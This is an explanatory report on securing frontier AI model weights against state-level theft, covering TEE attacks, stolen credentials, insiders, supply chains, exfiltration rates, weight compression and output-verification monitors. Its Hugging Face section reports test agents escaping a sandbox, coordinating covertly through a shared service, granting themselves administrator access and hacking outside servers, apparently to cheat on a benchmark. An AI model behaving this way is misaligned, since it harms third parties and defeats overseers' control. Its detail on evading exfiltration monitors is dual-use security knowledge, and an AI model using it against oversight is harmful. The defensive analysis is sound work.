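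For a developer, the forged attestation is probably worse than the attacker reading memory. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at leisure and use the key to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. If the developer's key management system accepts any genuine Intel processor, it will release the data key at step 4. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key management system, but would not need physical access to the developer's servers.

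A developer that knows its own machines can close this route fairly cheaply. Chuang and colleagues suggest either releasing secrets only to a list of individual processors known to be in secure places, or checking that the hardware is inside a trusted data centre. The attacker then has to reach a machine on the list. This is a good measure, but it relies on the data centre's locks and staff, which a TEE was supposed to make less important.

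The underlying weakness is harder to fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to memory encryption that always turns the same value, at the same place in memory, into the same scrambled text, so an observer can notice when a value recurs without being able to decrypt it. Intel's older protection for personal computers avoided this but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave it up on servers to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated to them that updates cannot change the encryption circuits in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026".

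*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that used only software, with no physical access, to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which came out in 2021. AMD's attestation keys derive from this secret, so someone who has it can make an insecure processor attest that it is fully updated. The result covers one older generation of processors, but it means a developer cannot count on guards and fences to keep attestation keys safe.

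### Why "out of scope" does not help against a state

AMD and Intel did not dispute the TEE.fail findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, although Intel acknowledges elsewhere that attackers can use WireTap and Battering RAM against its attestation keys. Thiergart and colleagues write that the threat models for commercial AI chips also exclude physical attacks.

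This position is defensible for most customers. A hospital that rents cloud servers mainly worries about hackers and careless administrators, and can leave physical security to a large cloud company. TEE.fail is also harder to use than its price suggests. Schneier notes that it takes only three minutes but also requires the attacker to have compromised the operating system's core, so a data centre could stop it with either good locks or well-run software.

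States are good at getting physical access to machines, which is the part the makers leave out. The equipment costs under $1,000, within the budget that RAND gives its weakest grade of attacker, an amateur. Getting a person or a device next to the right machine costs more, but states have people whose job this is. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes. A device could also arrive with the server. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked described American agents intercepting network equipment in transit and fitting it with implants before delivery.

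The developer is even more exposed if the data centre is in the attacking state, because that state's officials may be able to enter with a warrant. A TEE would then protect the developer only against people without physical access, who are not the main threat.

TEEs are still useful against states. Foreign services that work entirely over the internet are a much more common problem than those with an agent in the server room, and a TEE makes remote theft considerably harder. But a state may be able to read the weights even when the attestation is valid.

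### Proposed answers

#### Sealing the whole model in a secure module

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research which areas of AI security mattered most. Confidential computing, which means protecting data with TEEs, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module came eighth. The module would be specialised hardware that guards weights against theft and misuse.

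The idea resembles the hardware security module that holds a master key, but a model is much harder to seal in. A key module stores a few bytes and does small calculations, whereas a weight module has to perform all of the model's calculations inside its shell, because otherwise the weights would have to leave it. For Kimi K3, that would mean sealing in the equivalent of at least 16 B200 chips with their links, power supply and cooling, so the module would be closer in size to a cabinet than to a handheld device.

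The proposal assumes that the module's maker is honest and that nobody tampers with the module in the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. The proposal also assumes that people rarely need to open the module. If it erases itself when opened, technicians cannot simply replace a failed chip, and the developer must keep another copy of the weights somewhere for reloading. Such a module would suit a finished model that only answers questions, but researchers who change the weights every day would need a very different design.

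#### Scrambling the layout of memory

CloakLM is designed to make stolen data useless rather than to prevent theft. Serving programs normally store weights in long, orderly stretches of memory, so someone who copies the raw contents can work out where each layer of the model begins and ends. CloakLM shuffles the weights, scatters them across the chip's physical memory and limits the traffic that an eavesdropper could exploit. The serving program keeps the map needed to reassemble them. CloakLM needs no new hardware, and Jain and colleagues report speeds close to those of an unprotected system on Llama and Qwen models.

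CloakLM makes nearly the opposite assumption from a TEE. It trusts the server's operating system, drivers and firmware, and gives no protection if an attacker controls them, because the attacker can then read the map. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Against a state, CloakLM might turn a quick theft into a slow one. But all the pieces are readable, and a state can put many people and computers to work for years on fitting them together. CloakLM seems worth adding to a TEE, since it covers the AI chip's unencrypted memory, but not worth much alone.

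#### Splitting a model between secure and ordinary chips

Another approach keeps a small, essential part of the model inside a TEE and runs the rest, in disguised form, on a fast ordinary chip. This is useful because TEEs on phones and other small devices are too slow and have too little memory to run a whole model.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) reviews earlier schemes of this kind and finds that several no longer work. One of them, NNSplitter, disguised 0.002 per cent of the weights, on the theory that the model is useless without them. But other researchers found that trained weights, sorted by size, form a smooth curve, and that the disguised weights stand out from it. An attacker who finds them only has to retrain those weights to get a nearly perfect copy.

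Schemes that disguise all the weights are usually slow, and attackers have undone some of them by comparing the disguised weights with the public model the developer started from. This second weakness matters less for a frontier model trained from scratch, because there is no public model to compare it with.

Zheng and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that they say avoids these problems and slows the model only slightly. They built it for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, whereas large language models mostly use a different design. A more serious problem is that they assume the TEE is perfectly secure. After TEE.fail, that assumption is unsafe even against a hobbyist, let alone a state. In their scenario the customer has the device, which makes physical attacks easiest, and anyone who extracts the small secret held in the TEE defeats the whole scheme.

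#### Better AI chips

Thiergart and colleagues ask for changes to AI chips. Their draft standard for SL5 lists features that a chip would need to protect weights even from an attacker who controls the server around it or physically attacks it. Current products have only some of these features.

| What the draft standard requires | Current commercial chips |
|---|---|
| The AI chip itself controls who can read its memory | On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the B200, this depends on the main processor's TEE |
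| The AI chip checks that all code it runs is authorised | Also depends on the main processor's TEE on Blackwell |
| Encrypted links between AI chips | Available on Blackwell |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including computing cores and memory | Makers' threat models exclude physical attacks |
| No way to combine permitted operations to smuggle data out | No mechanism yet |

The dependence on the main processor is the most worrying gap, because the attacks of 2025 targeted main processors. Even if a Blackwell chip is secure, it may lose its protection when the security of the Intel or AMD chip beside it fails.

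The last row describes what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. A compromised server might request a series of authorised operations that are harmless individually but together copy weights to somewhere the attacker can read. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the main processor from the set of trusted parts and has the AI chip verify both the individual operations and their order. A developer could also restrict its chips to a few large, pre-checked programs. This needs no help from the chip maker, but it makes the developer's own software more complicated, and it is unclear whether researchers could still run their experiments.

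The standard is based on the premise that data has to be unencrypted somewhere during computation, and it is meant to confine that data to the inside of one tamper-resistant chip. Its security therefore still depends on an honest chip maker and a supply chain that nobody has tampered with. It also depends on chip makers building these chips, which would mean no longer treating physical attacks as someone else's responsibility. New security features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot influence a chip's design once it is finished. Their target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, and they list it as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

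## Passwords, software flaws and people with access

Encryption and shielded chips keep out people who are not authorised to see the weights. An intruder who can impersonate one of the developer's authorised staff or programs does not have to defeat either protection.

A researcher who wants to run an experiment on a frontier model needs an identity, meaning an account in the company's directory. She authenticates, or proves that the account is hers, usually with a password and a second proof such as a code from her phone. The system then checks her permissions, which may let her run the model but not retrain it. If they cover her request, the system opens a session and gives her computer a session token, a string of characters that her computer can use instead of the password until the token expires. Programs log in too, usually with keys instead of passwords, and an AI company may well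 have more program accounts than employees.

The system checks a credential at every stage but cannot verify who is presenting it. If a thief sends a valid request using a researcher's credentials, the key management system unwraps the data key and the server decrypts the weights, as they would for the researcher. A stolen session token can be more useful than a stolen password because the researcher has already passed the second authentication check.

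### Stolen logins

Tricking someone into handing over a credential, known as social engineering, is cheap. RAND cites a ready-made service that even an amateur could afford, which gets past common two-factor login checks for $400 a month. Such services show the victim a fake login page, relay the password and code to the real site, and keep the session token it returns. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, used social engineering to get into Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other companies.

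The usual defence against password theft is a hardware token, a small device that holds a secret key. It signs a fresh challenge from the website together with the site's address, so a signature made for a fake address does not work at the real one. Employees never see the key, so they cannot read it out to an attacker. RAND recommends these tokens for sensitive operations from SL2 upwards. They protect the login but not the session that follows, so malicious software on a researcher's laptop can still send commands in her name. An attacker may also persuade the help desk that she has lost her token and should be given another way to log in.

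Guessing passwords is even cheaper. About 6 per cent of all passwords are among the 1,000 most common. If a company had 100 staff who chose passwords the way most people do, and no password rules, there would be a 99.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.94^100) that at least one of them used a password from that list. Password rules and a second login check mostly prevent this, but RAND reports that weak passwords still accounted for nearly half of security incidents among Google Cloud's customers.

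Attackers can find many credentials without guessing, because someone has left them in the open. RAND cites a count of 5.5 secrets, such as keys and passwords, per 1,000 changes that programmers submitted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Companies scan their code for such leaks, and they can also make credentials expire quickly. A key that lasts an hour is useless to someone who finds it in old code a month later. But every program then has to keep fetching new keys, and work stops if the system that issues them breaks down. Short lifetimes also don't stop an intruder who can issue credentials, as the Microsoft key thieves could.

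After stealing a minor credential, attackers try to expand their access. The intruder who broke into LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, used a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. The intruder recorded the employee's keystrokes to get a password, then used it to open sensitive company files.

The standard defence is to give each account only the permissions its work requires. But companies often keep "break glass" accounts that override the normal limits in an emergency, and experts told RAND that some legal and administrative staff have similar powers. At SL5, RAND would remove every alternative route to the encryption keys, so a developer that lost its keys would also lose its model.

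### Software flaws and unguarded copies

An intruder may not need a credential if the software that checks credentials, or runs beside the weights, has a flaw. Installing updates promptly protects against known flaws. Zero-days, flaws for which no update exists yet, are harder to defend against. RAND gives market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day, so an OC4 budget of $10 million would buy four of the most expensive. An earlier RAND study found a median of five years between a zero-day's discovery by someone who meant to exploit it and its discovery by an outsider.

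States can also get zero-days without buying them. Chinese law requires people who find zero-days to report them to the government before they tell the affected company, and RAND cites reports that the government uses this information for attacks. Extra layers of security can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 may have one for each layer and another for the monitoring software. This difference is a large part of RAND's case for requiring four independent layers at SL4.

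Simple mistakes can make this effort unnecessary. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers published a link that accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private files, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The files were over 13 times the size of Kimi K3's weights at one byte per weight.

Forgotten copies are a particular danger for AI developers because training produces so many. A training run saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished weights, in case a machine fails. Researchers make temporary copies and forget to delete them, and backup systems copy everything again. RAND notes that intruders at Uber got user data from backups in a less secure system. It recommends that developers keep weights only on servers and track every copy from SL2, and keep them on dedicated machines from SL3. These rules are tedious for researchers, but RAND treats them as a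 precondition for many other controls, and a developer can hardly guard copies it doesn't know about.

Attackers can also bypass a secure login by finding a less secure way in. A company may require hardware tokens on its main login page but still run an old email system that accepts a password alone. Attackers got into the software company Citrix through such a system. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, once left consoles for managing their servers open to the internet without a password. Password resets and emergency procedures need the same scrutiny as the main login but tend to get less.

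### Working with weights without reading them

Very few of the people who work with a model need the file containing its weights. RAND therefore recommends that, from SL3 upward, staff reach the weights only through a narrow software interface. A researcher can use the interface to run the model or train it further on her data, and it returns an answer or a score but never the raw weights. Someone who steals her credential has only the same options, but may still be able to misuse the model.

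The interface has to be small enough for the security team to check thoroughly, and RAND wants it to contain as little outside code as possible. This conflicts with the needs of scientists who study how a model works internally, because they want to read and change its internals. Each new feature that researchers request gives the security team more to check, and a sufficiently flexible interface might let a thief reconstruct the weights piece by piece.

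For the few operations that need the raw file, such as moving it to another data centre, a developer can require two people to approve. How much this helps depends on how many people have such access. Suppose each of them has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of becoming a thief or losing control of their account to one. With n people, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.99^n. If a theft requires two compromised people, the relevant chance is that at least two are compromised, which is 1 − 0.99^n − n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1).

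| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |

The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend much on it. Two-person approval adds a great deal of protection in a group of 20 but almost none in a group of 500. This supports the experts who told RAND that the number of people with access should be cut to the low tens. Narrow interfaces make that more practical because they let everyone else keep working without the file.

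The last column is probably too optimistic. A state that had hacked one employee would not wait for a second random compromise, because it could target the colleague who usually approves her requests. People also get used to clicking "approve" without checking.

### Insiders

Bribes, blackmail and planted employees give an attacker real credentials and a plausible reason to use them. RAND points out that a foreign service can recruit someone without revealing itself, by posing as a business partner or, for an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, as a campaigner for openness. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at that level.

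Vetting can catch false employment histories, heavy debts and some undisclosed foreign ties. It is weaker against people who change after they are hired, or whose relatives a foreign government can threaten. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen did enormous damage from inside the FBI. Their agencies screened staff much more closely than a technology company does. Strict vetting would also slow hiring in a field that recruits worldwide, and could drive away honest people with family in countries considered a security risk.

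Separation of duties, which depends less on judging character, means splitting a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the person who administers the storage cannot use the keys, and the person who can copy weights cannot edit the logs that record the copying. A thief then needs an accomplice or a second stolen credential. Splitting jobs this way takes up staff time, especially when something breaks at night and the second person is unavailable.

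#### The Google engineer

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The indictment cited more than 1,000 files, although Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 at trial. The charges concerned files about Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, not model weights.

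Meanwhile, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge several times to make it appear that he was at the office. The original indictment also alleged that he pasted material into a note-taking app and turned the notes into PDFs before uploading them, which helped him evade Google's monitoring. According to the indictment, Google found the uploads only at the end of December 2023, after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

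Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, and later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

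At sentencing the judge called Ding's theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". His August ruling, however, described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This should worry developers more than a brilliant operation would, because if a disorganised amateur could take files from Google for nearly a year, a trained agent could presumably do at least as well.

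Ding's case is less discouraging for protecting weights. His job gave him access to technical documents that engineers have to read, so an interface that never reveals the contents would be useless for those documents, though it could work for weights. A terabyte-sized file of weights would also have been much harder to smuggle out as PDFs.

### Suppliers

A developer also relies on people it did not hire. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for thousands of companies, through a customer-support contractor. Up to 366 of its customers were at risk, although Okta later concluded that the intruders had reached only two. Attackers got into the American retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning contractor.

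A Chinese group used a subcontractor's credential to break into the network of the US Office of Personnel Management, which held tens of millions of records from background checks on government workers. The records describe people's debts, foreign contacts and family problems, so the breach gave a foreign state information it could use to choose whom to pressure.

Software suppliers may be volunteers. In 2024 an engineer investigating a half-second delay found a backdoor in a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using a false name had spent about two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer. The backdoor would have let its owner into many servers through their remote login software.

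RAND wants suppliers to be as secure as the developer from SL3 upwards, and outsiders' access to be restricted further at SL4. At SL5, it would have developers use only software they wrote themselves or got from an extremely reliable source. This last requirement would be very expensive, because developers build on large amounts of free code that they would have to check or rewrite.

### The Hugging Face incident

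In July 2026 an attack that nobody had ordered involved several of these weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account. The company was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to develop working attacks. It ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to be sealed off from the internet, and switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. Before this, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

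The agents could reach one shared service, which fetched software packages, and many used the same credential for it. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for each other on this service, and some used a flaw in it to get onto the internet. In late June, agents gave themselves administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The service broke down on 4 July, and responders then discovered the takeover. They rebuilt the service and withdrew the shared credential from new work. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents got back onto the internet the next day.

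On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could use them. The next day, agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and began running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had also taken four private code repositories and credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

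OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents used the shared service as a secret message board to carry out the attack together.

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions online. The agents used forbidden methods more often when tasks were hard and they had longer to work. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks they discussed with each other were among the 198 that no model had solved.

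OpenAI gives no estimate of how long people would have needed. Skilled human intruders can sometimes spread from one machine to others within an hour, so 13 hours alone is not superhuman. More strikingly, the agents found several new flaws and built tools to exploit them within days. On RAND's scale, an attack of this breadth looks more like the work of a professional team over weeks or months, although nobody has run the comparison.

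Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI detected unusual activity inside its own network. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It means that OpenAI took a week after the intrusion ended to realise that its own agents were responsible.

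The alarm had detected agents running on another internal model. These agents had found a signing key that earlier agents left behind, and used it to make themselves administrators again. They then obtained tokens for the services that manage OpenAI's cloud identities and stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. But this incident may matter more for the security of weights than the attack on Hugging Face, because a spy trying to steal weights would want this kind of access.

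OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and locked down the weights of the models involved. It has since removed the shared package service from this research environment and added two independent layers of network isolation for risky work. Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI claims these monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but its earlier monitoring also raised an alarm in time, and staff let the test continue.

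No state was involved, and the agents had advantages that a foreign intelligence service would have to gain for itself. They started inside OpenAI's network with a working credential, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off their safeguards. In later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI provides for customers cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is reassuring about ordinary customers, but a state running its own model would leave those restrictions out.

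The incident is therefore good evidence that exposed credentials, a shared service and an ignored alert can defeat a system's careful isolation. It is much weaker evidence about stealing a frontier model, because an intruder who gains access must also move a very large file. Kimi K3's weights would be nearly 4,000 times as large as a 731-megabyte test file that the agents downloaded.

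## Getting the weights out of the data centre

An employee might carry a model's weights out on a drive, but a spy in another country has to send terabytes over the developer's own network connection without anyone noticing. A frontier model's size is therefore a defence, because a transfer that large is harder to hide in ordinary traffic than a stolen password or email.

A model's size does little to stop a thief with a fast, unguarded connection. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would take about six hours to send over a one-gigabit line, which some homes have, and data centres have far faster ones. Size is only an obstacle if the developer limits how much data can leave, or watches the traffic so closely that the thief has to send the data slowly.

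### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put this into a simple formula. They assume that an intruder already controls a server holding the readable weights. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder has to hide the stolen data inside answers to accounts that the intruder also controls. The theft then takes T days:

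T = M / (c × E × N × s)

- M is the size of the model in bits.
- c is the factor by which the thief compresses the weights.
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief controls.
- s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

The paper puts M × c in the numerator because its c is a fraction such as 1/32. Here c is the compression factor, 32. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief escapes detection for T days with probability (1 − p)^T.

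Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and that a thief sends out 10^11 bits (12.5 gigabytes) a day. The theft takes 160 days. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent each day, it succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. If the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the theft takes 10 days and succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If the developer then cuts its limit on outgoing data to a tenth, the theft takes 100 days and the chance of success falls to about 37 per cent.

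Brown and colleagues estimated the factors for a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights. They assumed that a thief could control at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users, and hide data in at most a tenth of the output. At those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
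| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Running 200,000 fake accounts would be a large operation, and with 2,000, theft would take 100 times as long as the table shows. But the rows differ greatly. Adding speech and video to a service makes theft much easier, unless the developer physically separates the language model from the systems that produce sound and pictures, as Brown and colleagues suggest. Then only text has to leave the most closely guarded servers. Separation would not help with a model that generates the pictures itself.

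The detection rate is the weakest part of the formula. Brown and colleagues used 0.1 per cent a day in their estimates, call the value "highly situational" and acknowledge that they ignore the extra attention a faster theft might attract. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about 14 months. With a 1 per cent chance of detection each day, they would have had a 1.4 per cent chance of lasting that long; at 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 65 per cent. This suggests that 1 per cent is optimistic against a capable state, though one case is weak evidence, especially since those intruders did not have to move a frontier model.

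The formula also assumes that each day brings an independent chance of detection, but monitoring that misses a theft on the first day may miss it on the hundredth for the same reason. Slowing a thief down helps much less if the monitoring cannot see the theft. Suppose there is an even chance that it cannot, and that otherwise it has a 2 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day. The chance of detection on the first day is still 1 per cent, but the 160-day theft now succeeds 52 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent.

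### How far a thief can compress a model

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, often to half or a quarter of their original size. They can't compress them much further, because the compressed model has to work immediately and at full speed. A thief can compress a model more, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with additional training.

Brown and colleagues tested how well this works on two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared their results with those of AQLM, an older method meant for models that must still run efficiently. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

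| Model | Bits per weight | Score, new method | Score, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (uncompressed) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (uncompressed) | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01 per cent of what Alibaba had used to train the model. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the ability must have come from the compressed file. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

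The larger model did much worse. At 1.52 bits it scored 14.5 points higher than with AQLM but 22 points lower than the original, losing nearly half of the original's margin over guessing. At 3.01 bits the new method had no advantage. But Brown and colleagues repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one. It may have needed more repair, and a state could use more tokens.

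The paper's most alarming figure, compression of 100-fold or more, has weaker support. It comes from Meta's Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed close to their original values even at 0.1 bits each, which would be 160-fold compression. But Brown and colleagues did not fully test what the compressed Llama models could do. They extrapolated from the error in the weights, and a small average error can still do serious damage if it falls in the wrong places.

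Even the 14-fold result may not carry over to frontier models. A small model's exam score after compression is poor evidence of whether a much larger model would keep its skill at tasks such as long hacking operations. Compression also helps the thief less if the developer already runs a compressed copy, since going from 4 bits per weight to 1.15 makes the file only 3.5 times smaller. Still, a developer would be unwise to base its upload limits on the size of the uncompressed file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by two of the same researchers suggesting that about one bit per weight is feasible, and warns that this could weaken such limits.

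### Limiting what leaves

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its network. They were among more than 100 security measures aimed mainly at attackers other than states. The company's systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had otherwise taken over much of its network would still find it very hard to copy the weights out before being detected. To introduce the controls, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also made it better at detecting other problems.

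Like RAND, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit. Their draft standard assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

The assumption fails for a popular chatbot. In Brown and colleagues' text-only scenario, the model takes up 3.6 terabytes and its 100 million users receive a total of 3 terabytes a day. If outgoing traffic were capped at that normal level, a thief who could use all of it would have the whole model in 29 hours. Customers would then get no answers, so a sensible thief would use much less of the traffic. At 1 per cent, the theft would take 120 days without compression and about a week with 16-fold compression.

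A model that only the developer's staff use is far easier to protect. If 1,000 employees each receive a megabyte of text a day, which is more than anyone could read, a limit of one gigabyte a day is enough. A thief who used the entire allowance would need nearly ten years to remove the same model, or about seven months after compressing it 16-fold. Researchers also produce large amounts of experimental data, but Thiergart and colleagues would keep the systems that need it inside the protected area and let out only summaries. They would also remove a model's hidden reasoning from its answers before the answers leave that area.

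RAND's experts disagreed sharply about egress limits, and the difference between internal models and mass-market services may explain part of the dispute. For an internal model, a strict limit has few drawbacks and protects the weights well. For a mass-market service, the limit must be high enough to handle busy days, or the developer will turn paying customers away. One-way data links don't remove the problem, because a service that answers customers needs at least one outbound link.

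Developers can set a tighter limit if they compress the answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, found that a smaller language model can compress chatbot text for an identical copy outside the protected area to restore. On real conversations, this cut answers to about a tenth of their size as plain token numbers, without changing a word. A tenfold saving like this would allow the tighter limit in the illustrative example above.

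They also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model drafted an answer, asked a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions and revised its draft, so that only ten bits had to leave the protected area. Of the problems that only the stronger model had originally solved, the small model then solved 23 to 72 per cent on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. But the stronger model's replies added little, so for now ten bits are a poor substitute for a frontier model's full answer. When the small model answered its own questions, it solved 19.1 per cent of such problems in school mathematics, compared with 23.3 per cent with help, and 36.4 per cent in programming, compared with 37.9 per cent. On competition mathematics it did better alone. The stronger model had also been given the correct answers for reference.

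### Checking the answers

A thief can stay within an egress limit and still hide data in the wording of the model's answers. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* suggests that the developer flag text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a careful thief can keep the wording natural. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter check.

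A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server then uses random numbers to pick one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Given the same question and the same seed, the model should pick nearly the same tokens again. This allows the developer to check its own servers:

1. A gateway logs every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the answers and works out which token the model should have picked at each position.
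3. Security staff investigate if the real answers differ more than honest ones would.

Answers vary slightly even when nobody has tampered with them, because chips round numbers differently depending on their workload. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could legitimately have been different. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in this variation, so the developer can calculate the most that could leak. If the check would accept k different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log2(k) bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two.

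Rinberg and colleagues ran the check on four open-weight models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity to carry information. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They expect a real thief to manage much less than the limit. But their calculation leaves out compression, and compressing the weights 16-fold would cut 200 days to less than two weeks.

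The check takes fairly little computing power, since a model can read a finished answer about three to five times as fast as it can write one, and the developer only has to check a sample. But it works only if the checking server and the logs have not been tampered with, and an intruder who has taken over one part of the network may well try to reach those too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checks on separate, largely disconnected machines. They also say that the method detects theft rather than preventing it, and is not sufficient alone. A developer could come closer to prevention by holding back every answer until it passed, but it would then have to check every answer, and customers would have to wait.

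False alarms are a bigger practical problem. A popular service produces hundreds of billions of tokens a day, so even a tiny error rate per token would create more alerts than security staff could handle. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a version of the 2025 check that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It flagged nearly all honest traffic and missed every attack by thieves who did not know the seed. The test is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately not specified how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

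The newer method combines evidence across whole answers into a score that works like a gambler's money. The score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a kind of mismatch that is rare in honest traffic, and falls when it doesn't. The researchers set the odds so that honest traffic never gives the gambler an advantage. Without an advantage, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the game lasts, so the alarm sounds at 200. Allowing for errors in setting the odds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This holds only while customers' questions and the serving software stay similar to those used to set the odds, so a fast-changing company may have to reset them often.

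In tests on four models, this method caught every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Thieves who knew the seed were harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the method always caught them when they leaked about 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught them within 250 answers, even when they leaked 0.03 bits per token.

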